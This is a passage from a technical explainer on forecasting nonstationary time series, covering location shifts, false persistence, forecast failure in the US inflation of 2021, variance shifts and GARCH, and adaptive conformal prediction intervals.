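Abdikhadir (2025), in *Modelling Nonstationary Time Series using Trend-Stationary Hypothesis*, follows this approach, modelling a series as a trend whose slope can change at estimated dates, plus a fixed seasonal pattern and ARMA noise. On 72 series from a 2016 forecasting competition, the model was more accurate than ARIMA and several other established methods on four error measures. This shows that differencing isn't necessary for good forecasts of trending series. But the model differs from ARIMA in how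 it treats breaks and seasonality as well as trends, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Its forecasts extend the last segment of the trend, so they go wrong if the slope changes again.

### The forecast period

Longer records and better tests would reduce many of these difficulties, but they would not show whether the series will remain stationary after the forecast origin. Suppose the mean in the numerical example is 50 up to date 100, then either stays at 50 or moves to 70 at date 101. The first 100 values have the same distribution in both cases, so any test based on them will reject stationarity equally often.

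A forecaster can judge the risk of such a change only by knowing what affects the data, such as a new law, a new technology or a planned change in how the series is measured.

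## When the mean shifts

Suppose the mean in the numerical example moves from 50 to 60 and stays there, while φ remains 0.8 and the innovations keep their standard deviation of 3. Only the constant in the equation changes, from 10 to 12, since 60 × (1 − 0.8) = 12. This change is smaller than a typical innovation, but it moves the long-run mean by two standard deviations of the series. The forecaster doesn't know about the change and keeps using the old equation.

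### The error of a model that keeps the old mean

From a forecast origin n after the shift, the value h steps ahead and its forecast are

Yₙ₊ₕ = 60 + 0.8ʰ(Yₙ − 60) + future innovations

Ŷₙ₊ₕ = 50 + 0.8ʰ(Yₙ − 50).

The latest value cancels when we subtract the second line from the first, and the average error is

(1 − 0.8ʰ) × 10.

The latest value already reflects the new mean, so the error comes only from the weight the forecast puts on the old mean. That weight is 1 − 0.8ʰ, which grows with the horizon h.

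The table shows the average error and compares this model's mean squared error with those of the no-change forecast and the same model using the new mean of 60. The figures apply once the series has settled around 60.

| Steps ahead | Average error, old mean | Mean squared error, old mean | Mean squared error, new mean | Mean squared error, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
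| 2 | 3.6 | 27.7 | 14.8 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 67.5 | 22.3 | 33.6 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 104.4 | 24.7 | 44.6 |
| Very many | 10.0 | 125.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

After the shift, the model that had been exactly right forecasts worse at every horizon than a rule that needs no estimation. Its 95% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time at one step ahead, 57% at ten steps and 48% at long horizons.

The errors do not shrink over time, because new observations change only the starting point of each forecast, not the mean it returns to. About three-quarters of the one-step forecasts are too low. Even so, the shift takes a while to notice. The one-step errors average 2 with a standard deviation of 3, so a forecaster needs about nine of them before their average is two standard errors from zero.

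Here the series approaches its new mean gradually. If it starts at 50, its expected values are 52, 53.6, 54.9 and so on. A series can also jump by the full 10 at once, for example when a statistical office changes a definition. Forecasts made before the jump miss by 10 on average for every period from the jump onward. The formula above applies to forecasts made afterwards.

### A shift that looks like persistence

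The obvious remedy is to re-estimate the model, but the record now mixes two means. Let τ be the share of the record before the shift and δ the size of the shift. In a long record, the sample mean settles at 50 + (1 − τ)δ. Values before the shift then lie (1 − τ)δ below the sample mean on average, and later values lie τδ above it. Two values a few steps apart nearly always come from the same side of the shift, so the product of their deviations gains a positive amount, which averages

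τ × (1 − τ)²δ² + (1 − τ) × τ²δ² = τ(1 − τ)δ².

This amount is the same at every lag. *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (Casini, Deng and Perron, 2021) proves the result for any number of shifts. With several segments, one multiplies the two shares in each pair of segments by the squared difference between their means, then sums over all pairs. The amount is positive whether the mean rises or falls.

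A shift of 10 in the middle of the record adds ¼ × 100 = 25 to both the variance and the lag-one autocovariance, so the variance rises from 25 to 50 and the autocovariance from 20 to 45.

| Lag | Autocorrelation without a shift | With a shift of 10 at mid-sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

In a very long record, the autocorrelations level off at 0.5 instead of falling to zero, although each deviation depends on the previous one just as it did before the shift. With 100 observations, the autocorrelation is about 0.88 at lag one and about 0.37 at lag ten. The lag-ten value is below 0.5 partly because ten of the 90 pairs at that lag straddle the shift. Without a shift, 100 observations would give about 0.77 at lag one and 0.02 at lag ten.

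This slow decline is why a location shift can pass for long memory or a unit root, as Diebold and Inoue, and also Perron, found. *Fractional integration and cointegration* (2022) notes that in 1997 Lobato and Savin also pointed to a changing mean as a reason tests find long memory where there is none. Casini and his co-authors credit Perron with showing in 1990 that a level shift biases the estimated autoregressive coefficient towards one. In the numerical example, a mid-sample shift of 20 would raise the lag-one autocorrelation to 0.96.

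This changes how long shocks appear to last. With φ = 0.8, a deviation halves in about three steps, but with φ = 0.9 it takes almost seven. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* concludes that if US output is correctly described as stationary around a shifted trend, earlier studies attributed too much persistence to shocks.

For short-range forecasts, the false persistence is partly helpful. An AR(1) fitted to the mixed record has a mean of 55 and φ = 0.9, so once the series has settled around 60, its average error is

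(1 − 0.9ʰ) × 5.

The average error is only 0.5 at one step, compared with 1 if the forecaster had updated the mean to 55 but kept φ at 0.8. The higher φ puts more weight on the latest value, which already reflects the new mean. The mean squared error at one step is 9.5, slightly better than the no-change forecast and close to the best possible 9. Hendry describes the same process in economic models, whose forecasts keep returning to an outdated mean until re-estimation moves the models towards a unit root or corrects for the shift.

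The average error grows at longer horizons, reaching 3.3 at ten steps and approaching 5, because the forecasts return to 55, a level around which the series has never varied. This problem is hard to detect from the fit, because the re-estimated model's residual variance is 9.5, barely above the true innovation variance of 9.

Re-estimation also works slowly. If only the last tenth of a long record comes after the shift, the estimated mean is 51 and the estimated φ is about 0.85. The average error is still 1.3 one step ahead and 7.2 ten steps ahead.

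Casini and colleagues recommend computing the autocovariances in short stretches of the record, each with its own mean, and averaging the results, so that a shift distorts only the stretches that contain it. The stretches can't be too short, because subtracting the mean of a short stretch also removes some of the genuine slow swings.

The distortion also matters when judging forecasts. To test whether one method forecasts better than another, analysts usually divide the average difference between the two methods' squared errors by a standard error computed from sample autocovariances. When a shift makes one method fail, the mean of this difference shifts too. This second shift inflates the autocovariances and hence the standard error, so the test may miss the failure. Casini and his co-authors find that the test loses the most power when the standard error is computed from autocovariances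 at many lags.

### Why location shifts cause forecast failure

Economists speak of forecast failure when forecast errors are much worse than a model's fit to past data led them to expect. Possible causes include missing variables, poor data, imprecise estimates and changing coefficients. In work that began in the 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry argued that unexpected location shifts matter far more than any other cause. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) sets out the argument in three steps.

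First, a wrong model does not fail as long as the series is stationary. Any stationary series can be written as a constant plus terms with mean zero. Leaving out some of these terms makes the forecasts less accurate but not biased, and the loss of accuracy already shows in the model's fit to past data. In the numerical example, always predicting 50 gives poor forecasts, but their mean squared error is the same in the future as in the past.

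In the second step, the coefficients on the mean-zero terms change. If φ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while the mean stays at 50, the old model's forecasts are too high when the series is above 50 and too low when it is below. These errors cancel on average, so they increase the variance of the forecast errors but don't create a bias.

The third step is the location shift, which biases the forecasts even if the model was exactly right before the shift. The bias lasts until the forecaster changes the estimated mean.

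Hendry and Mizon's *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling* emphasises that forecast bias depends on whether the long-run mean changes, not whether the constant in the equation does. Suppose again that φ falls to 0.5. If the constant rises from 10 to 25 too, the mean remains 25/0.5 = 50 and there is no bias, although both parameters have changed. If the constant stays at 10, the mean falls to 10/0.5 = 20, a shift of six standard deviations of the original series.

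Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, makes the argument more general by splitting the forecast error of an autoregression into eight parts:

- a change in the mean after the forecast origin, and a change in the coefficients;
- a misspecified mean, and misspecified coefficients;
- estimation error in the mean, and in the coefficients;
- a wrong measurement of the latest value;
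- the future innovations.

The three parts that concern coefficients average to zero, and so do the innovations. A misspecified or badly estimated mean can bias the forecast, but in a well-specified model with a freely estimated constant this error also averages to zero. An error in the latest observation acts much like a shift in the mean, but later data revisions reveal it. The main source of systematic failure is therefore a change in the mean, which for the AR(1) contributes (1 − φʰ) times the shift, as above.

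A simulation supports the claim that changes that don't shift the mean are harder to notice. Hendry generated 1,000 records of two related series, each with 120 observations. Halfway through, three of the four coefficients changed sign while the means stayed at zero. Standard tests detected this in fewer than a quarter of the records at best, even though he used the critical values for a known break date, which make detection more likely. A shift in the mean soon becomes obvious if it is several times the typical error, but a smaller one may not. Hendry and Mizon note that in many equations for economic growth, the average growth rate is only about as large as the typical error, so a moderate change in growth can go unnoticed for quite a few periods.

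They also describe a forecast failure whose cause is known. After the UK's Banking Act of 1984, banks began to pay interest on current accounts, and within about six quarters the rate rose from zero to near the market rate of about 12%. People moved large sums into these accounts. Existing models of the amount of money in circulation used the market rate as the cost of holding money, and their forecasts failed for years. Models that subtracted the new interest rate from the market rate forecast well once the change was visible, with the same estimated coefficients as before. Depositors still responded to the cost of holding money in the same way, but the average cost had changed.

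During the Great Recession, an autoregression that Hendry used to forecast US output up to eight quarters ahead kept predicting growth while output was falling sharply. Its forecasts returned to the past average growth rate, as forecasts from any model with a fixed mean do.

In his version of the argument, Hendry assumes that the latest value lies at the old mean on average, that the shocks are symmetrically distributed, and that the process is still stationary after the change. If the series has already settled around 60, its deviation from the old mean averages 10 instead of zero, so a change in φ also contributes to the bias. Castle and colleagues add that in practice parameters rarely shift one at a time, and that shifts usually take time to complete.

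The claim that changing coefficients cause no bias is also about an average over all the values the series may take, but forecasters usually experience only one episode. Suppose φ rises from 0.8 to 0.95 and the mean stays at 50. The series now makes long excursions from its mean. While it stays near 60, the old model predicts 58 but the true conditional mean is 59.5, so the errors average 1.5, not much less than the 2 caused by a location shift. Over a short period, a forecaster could easily confuse the change in φ with a location shift.

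### The US inflation forecasts for 2021

US inflation in 2021 is a good test of these ideas because nearly everyone underestimated it. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, measures inflation as the monthly rise in the consumer price index, scaled up to a yearly rate. By this measure it averaged 6.93% in 2021. His benchmark is an ARMA(1,1) estimated on monthly data from 1960 to 2020, as they stood in January 2021:

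yₜ = 0.49 + 0.86yₜ₋₁ + εₜ − 0.44εₜ₋₁.

The implied long-run mean is 0.49/(1 − 0.86) = 3.5%. Forecasting from December 2020, the model predicted inflation of 3.43% for January 2021 and 3.58% for December 2021, an almost flat line averaging 3.52%. Actual inflation exceeded the forecast in ten of the twelve months and reached 11.5% in October.

Professional forecasters did little better, even though they could revise their forecasts during the year. The Survey of Professional Forecasters predicted 2.5% in February, and its four forecasts over the year averaged 3.89%. The Blue Chip survey of business economists averaged 3.37%, and the Congressional Budget Office's two forecasts averaged 2.65%. The Federal Reserve's policy committee averaged 3.83%, for a slightly different price index. Even the Cleveland Fed's daily estimates, which use current petrol and oil prices, averaged only 4.49%. The failure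 was widespread, but these averages can't be used to rank the forecasters because they differ in what they forecast and when.

Stevanović attributes the failure to the fact that most of the months since 1960 belong to periods of low and stable inflation, so the estimated constant is close to the one for those periods. When a rare period of high inflation begins, a model with this constant will forecast too low at every horizon. The break came after the forecast origin, so no test for breaks in the data available then could have found it.

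He therefore borrowed information from the 1970s, when a large disruption of supply had also raised inflation, and did so in four ways:

- He re-estimated the ARMA(1,1) using only the data from 1973 to 1980.
- He took the errors that the model would have made for the twelve months from February 1978 and added them to the forecasts for 2021. This is a form of intercept correction, a general device for adjusting the level of a forecast.
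- He repeated the correction with the average errors from 96 forecast origins between 1973 and 1980.
- He estimated the model on all the data but gave more weight to months in which oil prices had grown about as fast as in December 2020.

He compared the results with those of models that should adapt better to change. A Markov-switching model can move between a low-inflation and a high-inflation regime, and another model lets its coefficients drift over time. Five machine-learning methods, including a random forest and a neural network, used about 128 economic series. All the forecasts start from December 2020. The last column of the table is the square root of the mean squared error of the twelve monthly forecasts.

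| Method | Average forecast for 2021 (%) | Typical monthly error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction with the errors of 1978–79 | 6.83 | 3.3 |
| ARMA(1,1) re-estimated on 1973–1980 | 6.19 | 2.4 |
| ARMA(1,1) weighted by oil price growth | 7.82 | 2.4 |
| Correction with average errors of 1973–1980 | 5.00 | 3.2 |
| ARMA(1,1) on 1960–2020 | 3.52 | 4.3 |
| Markov-switching autoregression | 3.29 | 4.6 |
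| Machine-learning average | 3.00 | 4.9 |
| Autoregression with drifting coefficients | 1.73 | 6.0 |

The correction using the errors of 1978–79 came within 0.1 points of the actual average, but this was partly luck, because its monthly errors largely cancelled over the year. It predicted 4.8% for June, when inflation was 10.1%, and 8.3% for August, when inflation was 3.4%. The re-estimated model was considerably more accurate month by month.

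The adaptive models failed because the shift had not yet appeared in the data. In December 2020 the Markov-switching model gave the high-inflation regime a negligible probability. The model with drifting coefficients did worst because it had adjusted in the wrong direction, toward the unusually low inflation of early 2020. Updating during 2021 helped only slowly. Stevanović re-estimated the ordinary ARMA(1,1) each month, and by September its forecasts were still no higher than about 5%.

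He concludes that the sample mattered more than the type of model. The comparison supports this because very different models failed on the full sample, while one simple model did much better on a different sample. Results for eight other US price indices also support it. The re-estimated model came closest for five of them, the model weighted by oil prices for two and the correction of 1978–79 for one. But these indices all reflect the same surge, so they are not eight independent tests. Weighting by oil prices made almost no difference for core inflation, which excludes food and energy. Both the weighted and ordinary models forecast 2.2%, and the outcome was 5.3%.

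In the estimates from 1973 to 1980 data, the constant is 0.83 instead of 0.49 and the autoregressive coefficient is 0.90 instead of 0.86, so persistence is higher and the implied mean is 8.3% instead of 3.5%. We can separate the two effects by changing one at a time, starting from the same January forecast of 3.43%. If only the persistence rises, the forecast stays at about 3.5%, because inflation starts near its mean. If only the mean rises, the forecast for the year averages almost 6%. The higher mean therefore accounts for the improvement, as Clements and Hendry would expect.

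However, one year is too short to establish that the mean had shifted permanently, because a temporary regime or a few large, persistent shocks would have produced a similar run of errors. Stevanović discusses a related account by Hajdini and Kurmann, in which people underpredict inflation because they expect a low-inflation regime to last longer than it does. He says their model can explain the forecast errors of the 1970s but not those after 2020. In both accounts, forecasts are too low because they return to a mean that no longer applies, but the accounts differ on why forecasters kept using that mean.

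### Choosing the 1970s without hindsight

The method's practical value depends on whether a forecaster in December 2020 could have picked a past surge as the model for 2021, a choice that is easy now that we know inflation surged.

Stevanović answers that the signs were visible. He says that oil prices were rising about as fast as at the start of the 1973 oil embargo, that monetary and fiscal policy was very loose, and that the New York Fed's index of global supply chain pressure was four standard deviations above its average. In his view, the 1970s were essentially the only period since the Second World War that combined a supply disruption with lasting inflation. The surge after the outbreak of the Korean War was short and came mainly from demand, and inflation fell in the 2008 financial crisis. He adds that in May 2021 he used the 1970s to produce forecasts far above any others available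 at the time, and that he had lived through hyperinflation in Yugoslavia.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The New York Fed's supply-chain index was not available in December 2020, because it was first published in January 2022, although data on shipping costs and delivery delays were. By May 2021, several months of rising inflation were already known. Stevanović says he chose 1978–79 for the intercept correction because inflation in those years resembled "the configuration observed in early 2021", which is after the forecast origin.

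That choice makes a large difference. Forecast origins between September 1977 and April 1979 give forecasts of 6% to 8% for 2021, but origins in 1974 and 1975 give negative ones, because inflation fell in the recession that followed the first oil shock. The re-estimated model is less sensitive. Stevanović tried 56 periods, starting between 1970 and 1977 and ending between 1978 and 1984, and 34 of them gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. This shows that the exact years matter little once the forecaster has settled on the 1970s, but not that the forecaster would have chosen that decade. The estimates also depend on the software. For 1973 to 1980, one program gave a forecast of 6.19% and another gave 7.69%.

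A better check is to apply the method to another year. Stevanović used the first oil shock to forecast 1979 inflation as of December 1978. Actual inflation was 12.45%, and the ordinary ARMA(1,1) predicted 8.00%. Correcting that forecast with the errors of 1973 gave 12.92%, and re-estimating the model on 1973 to 1975 gave 9.08%. Weighting by oil price growth is the only method that doesn't require the forecaster to choose a period. It gave 7.71%, worse than no adjustment, because oil prices were not yet rising quickly at the end of 1978.

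Inflation surged in both 2021 and 1979. Measuring how often the method raises false alarms would also require applying it to years when inflation stayed low even though oil prices rose quickly or supply was tight. In the numerical example, a forecaster who responds to a false alarm by switching to a mean of 60 when the mean is still 50 makes the same errors as before, but with the opposite sign. Stevanović acknowledges that his methods succeeded because 2021 resembled the 1970s, and he leaves the question of how to choose the right precedent systematically to future research.

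Until there is one, a forecaster can assign a probability to the precedent repeating. If the mean will be 60 with probability p and 50 otherwise, the long-range forecast with the smallest mean squared error is 50 + 10p. For 2021, a forecaster who gave a repeat of the 1970s a probability of one in three would have combined the forecasts of 3.52% and 6.19% into one of about 4.4%, which would still have been 2.5 points too low.

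## When the variance changes

Suppose the mean in the numerical example stays at 50 and φ at 0.8, but the standard deviation of the innovations doubles from 3 to 6. After a value of 60, the best forecast of the next value is still 58, because the autocorrelations haven't changed and future innovations still average zero. The forecast errors are larger but not biased. A forecaster who doesn't know about the change will still give a 95% interval of 58 ± 5.9. Because 5.9 is now slightly less than one standard deviation of the forecast error, the interval contains only 67% of outcomes.

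Coverage is 67% at longer horizons too, because doubling every future innovation doubles the standard deviation of every forecast error. The ratio of the actual miss rate to the nominal one is larger for intervals with higher nominal coverage.

| Stated coverage | Actual coverage | Misses compared with the number expected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48% | 2.6 times |
| 95% | 67% | 6.5 times |
| 99% | 80% | 20 times |
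| 99.9% | 90% | 100 times |

Re-estimating the variance helps only partly. If half the record comes from each regime, the estimated innovation variance is (9 + 36)/2 = 22.5, and the 95% interval extends 9.3 on either side of the forecast. It covers 99.8% of outcomes in the calm half and 88% in the turbulent half. The average is 94%, so overall coverage looks almost correct even though the interval is too wide in the calm half and too narrow in the turbulent half.

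### A moving variance in a stationary series

A run of large errors doesn't prove that the series has stopped being stationary. Just as the conditional mean of a stationary series changes with every observation, its conditional variance can change too. Robert Engle introduced a model of this kind in 1982, called ARCH (autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, where "heteroskedasticity" means unequal variance). Tim Bollerslev generalised it to GARCH in 1986. In the GARCH(1,1) model, each innovation is εₜ = σₜzₜ, where the zₜ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and

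σₜ² = ω + αε²ₜ₋₁ + βσ²ₜ₋₁, with ω > 0 and α, β ≥ 0.

The variance σₜ² depends on the size of the last innovation and on the previous variance, so large innovations, of either sign, tend to follow large ones. With β = 0, this is the simplest ARCH model.

The average of ε²ₜ₋₁ equals the average of σ²ₜ₋₁. If the long-run variance is constant, it must therefore satisfy σ² = ω + (α + β)σ², which gives

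σ² = ω/(1 − α − β).

The long-run variance is finite and positive only if α + β < 1, which is the condition for stationarity. The sum α + β also measures persistence, since the expected gap between the conditional and the long-run variance is multiplied by α + β at each step.

In the numerical example, α = 0.1, β = 0.85 and ω = 0.45 give a long-run innovation variance of 0.45/0.05 = 9, as before. The series still has mean 50, variance 25 and autocorrelations of 0.8ʲ. But if the innovation variance is at its usual 9 and an innovation of 9 arrives, the innovation variance for the next step is 0.45 + 8.1 + 7.65 = 16.2. The 95% interval for that step should then extend 7.9 on either side of the forecast instead of 5.9. The innovation variance's excess over 9 is expected to halve in about 14 steps, so the forecast error variance ten steps ahead is still 38, compared with 25 in the constant-variance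 case.

Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Modeling Volatility Dynamics*, explain how this fits into Wold's decomposition. GARCH innovations are uncorrelated, as the theorem requires, but they are not independent. Their autocorrelations look like those of white noise, so a forecaster has to examine the autocorrelations of the squared errors to find the dependence. If the innovations were independent, the error variance would depend only on the forecast horizon. With GARCH innovations it also depends on recent shocks, so a forecaster who ignores them discards useful information. An interval of constant width can still have the right average coverage over a long period, but its misses come in clusters.

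A change in the long-run variance is a different problem. Suppose the innovation standard deviation doubles permanently, from 3 to 6, and the forecaster keeps the GARCH model above. The larger innovations raise the estimated variance to an average of (0.45 + 0.1 × 36)/(1 − 0.85) = 27, three-quarters of the true 36, so coverage one step ahead recovers to nearly 90%. However, the model's variance forecasts still return to 9 at long horizons, so coverage there falls back towards 67%. Forecasts from an autoregression go wrong in the same way when they keep returning to an old mean.

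### Variance shifts that look like persistence

If the forecaster re-estimates the GARCH model on a record containing such a shift, the estimate of α + β will be too high. The squares of GARCH innovations follow an ARMA(1,1) with autoregressive coefficient α + β, so their autocorrelations shrink by this factor at each lag. A shift in variance shifts the mean of the squares, which adds the same amount to their autocovariance at every lag and so makes the autocorrelations shrink more slowly.

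Suppose the innovations are independent and normally distributed, and their variance rises from 9 to 36 halfway through a long record. Their squares have no autocorrelation within either half. Over the whole record, however, the shift adds ¼ × 27², or about 182, to every autocovariance of the squares. The variance of the squares is 1,559, so their autocorrelation is about 0.12 at every lag. A GARCH model can reproduce autocorrelations that don't fade only if α + β is close to 1.

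Hillebrand (2004), in *Neglecting Parameter Changes in Autoregressive Models*, gives a geometric explanation. In a plot of each period's variance against the previous period's, the points from each regime cluster around that regime's long-run variance. Since this value is the same on both axes, all the clusters lie on the 45-degree line. A single regression line through all the clusters therefore has a slope close to one, whatever the slope within each cluster. Hillebrand's proof for GARCH assumes that the conditional variances are observable, and the paper relies on simulations for the realistic case in which they are not.

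Real data fit this explanation. In *Persistence in variance, structural change, and the GARCH model* (1990), Lamoureux and Lastrapes used daily stock returns and simulations to confirm that ignoring structural shifts can exaggerate persistence. In *Is it really long memory we see in financial returns?*, Mikosch and Stărică fitted a GARCH(1,1) to three years of daily S&P 500 returns, starting in 1953, and found α + β = 0.831, which they contrast with a published estimate of 0.995 for 1953 to 1990. The effect of a shock on the variance halves in about four trading days under the first estimate and 138 under the second. Mikosch and Stărică also found higher variance during recessions, with the largest change between 1973 and 1975.

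The length of the period seems to matter more than the number of observations. Krämer and Tameze Azamo (2006), in *Structural Change and long memory in the GARCH(1,1)-model*, collected published estimates from daily data, which rise from 0.73 with 358 observations to 0.997 with 17,055. But about 3,000 hourly observations gave 0.4 to 0.7, while about 500 monthly ones gave more than 0.9. A shift is more likely to occur in a longer period, but measuring more often within the same period does not add shifts.

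*Nonstationarities in Financial Time Series, the Long-Range Dependence, and the IGARCH Effects* (Mikosch and Stărică, 2004) gives a theoretical basis for this account and presents it as a possible explanation. Long memory in the variance is another possible explanation, and one record is rarely enough to distinguish it from a few shifts. The choice between them affects forecasts. One GARCH estimate for weekly US stock returns has a persistence of 0.96, so 12% of a shock to the variance remains after a year. A model of similar returns that allows the variance to switch between regimes has a persistence of about 0.4, so only 3% remains after four weeks. If the shifts are real, the ordinary GARCH model's forecast intervals stay too wide for months after a brief disturbance.

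### August 2007

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs announced that GEO, one of its main hedge funds, was down 27% so far that year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Press reports said such events happen once in 100,000 years.

In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare a daily loss of 25 standard deviations would be if daily losses followed a normal distribution with a constant standard deviation and a year had 250 trading days.

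| Size of loss in standard deviations | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44 days |
| 3 | 3 years |
| 4 | 126 years |
| 5 | about 14,000 years |
| 7 | about 3 billion years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

Even a loss of seven standard deviations should happen less than once in the time since multicellular life began. Dowd and his co-authors conclude, with some sarcasm, that the bank was either incredibly unlucky or incompetent.

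They also consider the objection that real losses have fatter tails than the normal distribution, but dismiss it, arguing that even moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. Fat tails can matter far more than that. Under a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, a loss of 25 standard deviations would occur about once in 2,000 years.

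But fat tails alone do not explain several such days in a row, because if the days were independent, even this distribution would produce two in succession only about once in a billion years. A rise in the variance explains both the size of the losses and their clustering. If the true standard deviation that week was twenty times the model's, each loss was only 1.25 standard deviations, which a normal distribution produces on about one day in ten. The calculation cannot show what happened inside the fund, but it rules out normal losses with a constant standard deviation.

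### The pandemic months of 2020

Moderate changes in variance have little effect on the estimated coefficients. If the innovation standard deviation doubles halfway through a record of 100 values, least squares still estimates φ without systematic error in large samples, and the standard error rises only from 0.06 to 0.07. The change in variance was much more extreme in the spring of 2020, when US unemployment rose by 0.7 percentage points in March, about seven times its typical monthly change, and then by 10 points in April, to 14.7%.

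Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, studied how a change in variance affects a vector autoregression (VAR), a model in which each of several series depends on the past values of all of them. Their VAR used six monthly US series for employment, consumption and prices, from December 1988 to May 2020. They let the standard deviation of all the shocks rise by a separate factor in each of the last three months, and estimated these factors at about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. When they treated these months like any others, the model's predicted responses to a shock grew without limit, although the three months made up less than 1% of the record.

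In the numerical example, suppose a record of 100 ordinary values ends at the mean and is followed by three innovations of 51, 210 and 60, which are 17, 70 and 20 times the usual 3. With the mean known, least squares now gives φ ≈ 1.18, so each forecast is further from the mean than the last. Least squares minimises the sum of squared errors, and these few large errors outweigh all the others. The succession of large shocks therefore produces an estimate that implies strong dependence between one value and the next.

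The remedy is to divide both sides of each month's equation by that month's factor before estimating. April 2020 then gets 1/70² of the weight it would otherwise have. In the numerical example, this brings the estimate of φ back to 0.81.

When Lenza and Primiceri left out the three months, they got almost the same coefficients as with their own method, but the intervals were much too narrow. Estimating a model on data up to February 2020 means assuming that the following months will be as calm as the previous thirty years. Lenza and Primiceri instead assumed that the extra volatility would fade by about 20% a month. Starting from 20 times its normal level in May, the standard deviation would still be 16 times normal in June and more than twice normal a year later.

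They had no data after May 2020 to check this rate, so the width of their intervals depended on judgement. Their 2020 paper says that dropping the months "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but the abstract of the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), says only that it may do so. An ordinary GARCH model would not have removed the need for judgement because, as they point out, a model estimated on data in which volatility had changed by at most a factor of two or three would not capture such a jump well.

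### Adaptive conformal intervals

Another approach adjusts the interval according to how often it has missed, without modelling the variance. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses past forecast errors to set the interval's width. In the simplest version, a 95% interval extends on each side of the forecast by the distance that about 95% of past absolute errors did not exceed. The errors don't have to be normal, but they must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, which isn't true when their variance changes over time.

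Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore replaced the fixed miss rate with one that changes after every outcome. Let m be the target miss rate, such as 0.05, and mₜ the rate used to set the interval at date t. The update is

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + κ(m − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and κ is a step size. With κ = 0.005, a miss lowers the rate by 0.00475, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.00025, which narrows the next one slightly. One miss cancels out nineteen hits, so the rate has no tendency to drift when the interval misses one time in twenty.

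Adding up the updates over T dates gives

mₜ₊₁ − m₁ = κ × (mT − number of misses), with t = T.

The left-hand side can't become large. If the rate falls below zero, the method gives an infinitely wide interval, which cannot miss, so the rate rises again. If it exceeds one, the interval is empty and must miss. The actual share of misses therefore differs from m by at most

(the larger of m₁ and 1 − m₁, plus κ)/(Tκ).

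The guarantee needs no assumption about the data, not even that the series has a learnable distribution, but it is weak over short periods. With m₁ = 0.05 and κ = 0.005, the bound is 191/T, which allows a miss rate of up to 24% over 1,000 dates and almost 7% over 10,000. Performance is usually much better than this worst case.

Suppose the innovation standard deviation in the numerical example doubles, and the method continues to calibrate on a long record of errors from before the change. With a step size of κ = 0.005, the interval still misses about one outcome in five after 37 steps and one in ten after 55. A step size of 0.05 adapts ten times as fast, but when nothing has changed, a single chance miss widens the interval from 5.9 to 9.1 on either side. The smaller step size widens it only to 6.0.

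Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with GARCH forecasts and a target coverage of 90%. They show four stocks for which the fixed method clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than expected by chance. The adaptive method worked well partly because they divided each error by the GARCH forecast of volatility, and the adjustment has less to correct when the distribution of these scaled errors is nearly stationary. Without the scaling, coverage varied much more.

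### Average coverage and coverage at a given date

The long-run guarantee does not ensure the right coverage on any particular date. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) gives the extreme example of a method that issues the whole number line with probability 95% and an empty set otherwise. Its average coverage is exactly right, but its intervals are useless. The paper instead sums, over all dates, the gap between the target coverage and the coverage of the interval issued on that date.

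Simulations in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) also show why average coverage is a limited test. With stationary series, including a GARCH(1,1), most methods, adaptive or not, came very close to the 90% target. With a non-stationary series, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell to about 84%, while adaptive ones stayed near 90%. Good average coverage on the GARCH series doesn't mean that fixed intervals had the right width on turbulent days.

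Recent work has tried to speed up the adjustment. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recalculates all past errors whenever new data arrive, instead of only adding the latest one, and keeps the long-run guarantee. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) uses a model that predicts which regime the series is in. Its advantage is greatest in short series, where other methods have little time to react. But it needs enough observations from each regime and converges more slowly if regimes change often or unpredictably.

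Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, adapt the calibration to the current values of the predictors and obtain narrower intervals than existing methods, with valid long-run coverage. Gibbs and Candès left open what to do when outcomes arrive late, as they do for any forecast several steps ahead. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines how the best step size depends on that delay when the mean or variance shifts.

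Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, proved that a very strict long-run guarantee makes intervals worse when the data are stable. In 1,000 independent trials, a perfect 95% interval misses 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. The method of Gibbs and Candès keeps the total number of misses within a fixed distance of its target however long the series becomes, so to offset chance it must repeatedly make good intervals too wide or too narrow.

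Gui and colleagues study limits on how far the total number of misses over T dates may differ from its target. They find that if the limit is a multiple of √T or more, a method can satisfy it on every possible series and still match ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the data are independent with an unchanging distribution. If the limit grows more slowly than √T, some loss is unavoidable. Their method uses ordinary conformal intervals and overrides them only when the total would break the limit, and it achieves the best possible rate in both cases.

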